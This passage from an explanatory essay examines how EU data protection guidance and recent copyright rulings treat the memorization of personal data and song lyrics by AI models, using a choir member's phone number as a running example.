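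Fine-tuners often have better information than the corpus builder, because they may know exactly whose records they are using. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company wants to fine-tune a model on recent discussions among 5,000 people, whose full names and email addresses are in the data. The EDPB says the company should notify each of them.

Most people whose data ends up in a web corpus will get no such message. If contacting them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the developer may publish a general notice instead. The EDPB recommends that the notice include a searchable list of the scraped web addresses and collection dates. Elena Marsh could find the choir's website in that list, but only if she thought to look. The EDPB acknowledges that some people do not know their data is online, and that a website's failure to block scrapers does not mean those people have consented.

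The same problem limits opt-out lists, in which people identify themselves on particular sites and ask developers not to collect their data. These lists work best for people who already know about the risk. A system that relied on complaints would give more protection to the choir members who follow AI news than to the others.

### What European law asks of each company

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), puts most duties on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company that scrapes the web on a developer's documented instructions may be only a "processor", with the developer as controller. If the developer uses a corpus that another company scraped earlier, each is in principle responsible for its own use of the data. If the two decide together what to collect and why, they share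 responsibility. A developer who downloaded the choir's notice in a ready-made corpus therefore has duties towards Elena Marsh.

The EDPB's guidelines do not cover companies that scrape data only to supply it to others. The GDPR can still apply to these companies. But the argument for preventing leaks at both ends of the process depends on corpus builders, and the EDPB has given some of them the least guidance.

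The EDPB recommends filters that recognize the format of details such as phone numbers. It also suggests leaving out some online directories where anyone can look up contact details, since the people listed may not realize how accessible the information is.

The GDPR is stricter about certain sensitive data, including information about health, political opinions and sexual orientation, which companies may use only under specific exceptions. The newsletter's sentence about the alto in hospital therefore has more legal protection than Elena Marsh's number, even though a filter is much less likely to find it.

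A developer who scrapes the web will almost inevitably collect some sensitive data by accident. The EDPB looks for a solution in a 2019 ruling on search engines, in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the ban only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer may be able to rely on that ruling if its work is sufficiently similar to a search engine's, it did not intend to collect the data, and it cannot readily tell how much it has. It would also have to take precautions at every stage:

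- Before collection, set precise criteria, and exclude websites that typically contain such data.
- After collection, delete sensitive data as soon as anyone identifies it, including when the person concerned makes a plausible request.
- During development, test whether people can extract sensitive data from the model, and add output filters.
- After release, monitor the outputs and block any leaks. In the longer term, consider unlearning.

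The last duty falls on whoever uses the model in a product, in the example the hotel. The list resembles the argument for guarding both ends, but it also makes the developer responsible for what happens in between. This division is reasonable because it ties each duty to what a company can do at that stage. However, the guidelines are a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026.

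The hotel also has to consider how the developer made the model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers cases in which a model retains personal data that its developer used unlawfully. It advises regulators to consider whether the deployer checked the model appropriately, for instance by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a violation. The check should be more thorough when the risk to people is greater. But the leading developers disclose so little about their curation that a hotel may be able to do little more than search for published rulings.

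The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models addresses memorization mainly through copyright. Developers who sign it promise to use technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training material. A filter for song lyrics could help meet that promise, but it would not protect Elena Marsh.

### When is a model anonymous?

Some of these duties depend on whether the finished model contains personal data in the legal sense. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer trained it unlawfully, though it still applies to any personal data that users supply. If the model is not anonymous, a regulator that finds a violation can order the developer to erase some of the training data or, in serious cases, the whole dataset or the model.

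In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB says that a trained model is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters and someone may be able to extract it. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about a person directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through prompts, intentionally or not. Both assessments must take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

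The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", but it requires the condition to hold for every person in the training data. A low average leak rate is therefore not enough, and a model that protected everyone except Elena Marsh would not be anonymous.

The result can depend on who has access to the model. The EDPB says regulators may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one available to the public. Output filters can help a model pass the test for leaks through prompts, but not the test for direct extraction. The EDPB also warns that withstanding known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

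The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, concern data in general, but several points would matter for a model with published weights. A licence that forbids extracting personal information would offer little protection by itself, because the EDPB does not treat a ban in a contract as equivalent to one in law. The EDPB also cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify someone. Anonymous data becomes personal again if better techniques make identification likely enough. This could happen often for models, since newer extraction methods have repeatedly found text that older tests missed.

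The developer has to provide evidence that its measures worked. If a regulator cannot confirm that they did, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB suggests that regulators look for several documents, including an analysis of the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of parameters, but even a reassuring ratio would not rule out that the model had memorized a phone number.

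The opinion also suggests some voluntary measures that would help people in Elena Marsh's position. A developer could wait between collecting the data and training on it, to give people time to object. It could also let people report a leak along with the prompt that caused it, so that it could reproduce the leak and test whether unlearning had fixed it.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

Copyright courts disagree about a similar question. GEMA, the German music rights society, brought two cases before the Munich court. The court found in 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, and in July 2026 it ruled against Suno, a US company that generates music with AI. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages.

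The case against Suno involved six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found that the model's memorization of the songs was itself a reproduction, separate from the copies made for training and those in the outputs. It reasoned that the model must contain the songs because people can extract them, and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still hold a recognizable picture or recording. This contradicts the English ruling on Stable Diffusion in Getty Images' case against its developer, Stability AI.

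The comparison with compressed files usefully shows that a copy need not be exact or readable without software. But a JPEG file produces the same picture every time, while a model may produce a memorized passage in one attempt out of a thousand. The rulings also come from courts of first instance. They concern well-known songs, which appear on many websites, so they are weak evidence of how courts would treat a detail that appears on only one page.

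Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorized text is in the model before anyone prompts it, because training makes a model better at producing some texts than others. They add that the developer can always change the model. Some people deny that the weights contain anything like a copy. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that its models had reproduced, the economist Tyler Cowen replied that a toothpick contains the newspaper too, if you measure its length precisely enough and translate the number into English. On this view, the person writing the prompt is responsible for the copy.

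The prompt "Elena Marsh's phone number is" contains none of the number's seven digits. If a model without web access completes it correctly far more often than once in 10 million attempts, information about the number must have come from the model's weights. This makes the toothpick a poor comparison, because someone who reads an article off a toothpick supplies all the information by choosing the measurement and the code.

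US courts have yet to decide when a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find that it does only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this the most likely result under current law, but unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the copyright cases they discuss, but had no clients as of July 2026.) This test, like the EDPB's, depends on how hard extraction is. The EDPB's test is probably stricter for details about private people, because even a difficult extraction may count if someone is reasonably likely to attempt it.

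### Should the law apply only to outputs?

Stout argues that privacy law should focus on what models output. The brief describes weights as statistical relationships rather than retrievable records, and memorization as rare and mostly confined to repeated text. Stout warns that rules designed for databases could discourage useful models while preventing little harm, and also objects to treating a model's guess about a person as proof of a leak. The objection is fair, since many of the email addresses in the multilingual study were guessable.

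Part of the conclusion follows from Stout's definition of memorization. Stout counts memorization only when a model reproduces training text, so it can appear only in the output. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition does not limit memorization to the output.

Stout's evidence that memorization is rare is also less reassuring than it appears. Stout cites an early study of GPT-2 in which researchers confirmed 604 memorized passages among more than 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1 percent. But they found these by ranking the outputs and checking for matches, so the true share may be higher. Stout also classes phone numbers as highly predictable text, although only their format is predictable. Stout is more convincing in arguing that models are unlikely to reproduce a private person's details unless many websites have copied them, which fits the Hubble results.

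Stout reads the main US federal privacy statutes as covering particular organizations, such as healthcare providers, lenders and children's websites, and the ways they handle or disclose information. On this reading, a hospital could break the law by using a chatbot that reveals a patient's details, but the company that trained the model on web text would usually fall outside the statute. Stout says that California's broader privacy law also does not expressly treat model weights as personal information. Under a 2024 amendment, Assembly Bill 1008, however, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

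A rule about outputs works for a hotel's chatbot, because the hotel or its supplier can filter the answers. It works badly when a developer publishes the weights, because a stalker who downloads the model has sole control over its output. The developer can prevent a leak only before publishing the weights, by curating the corpus better, choosing another training method or deciding to keep the weights private.
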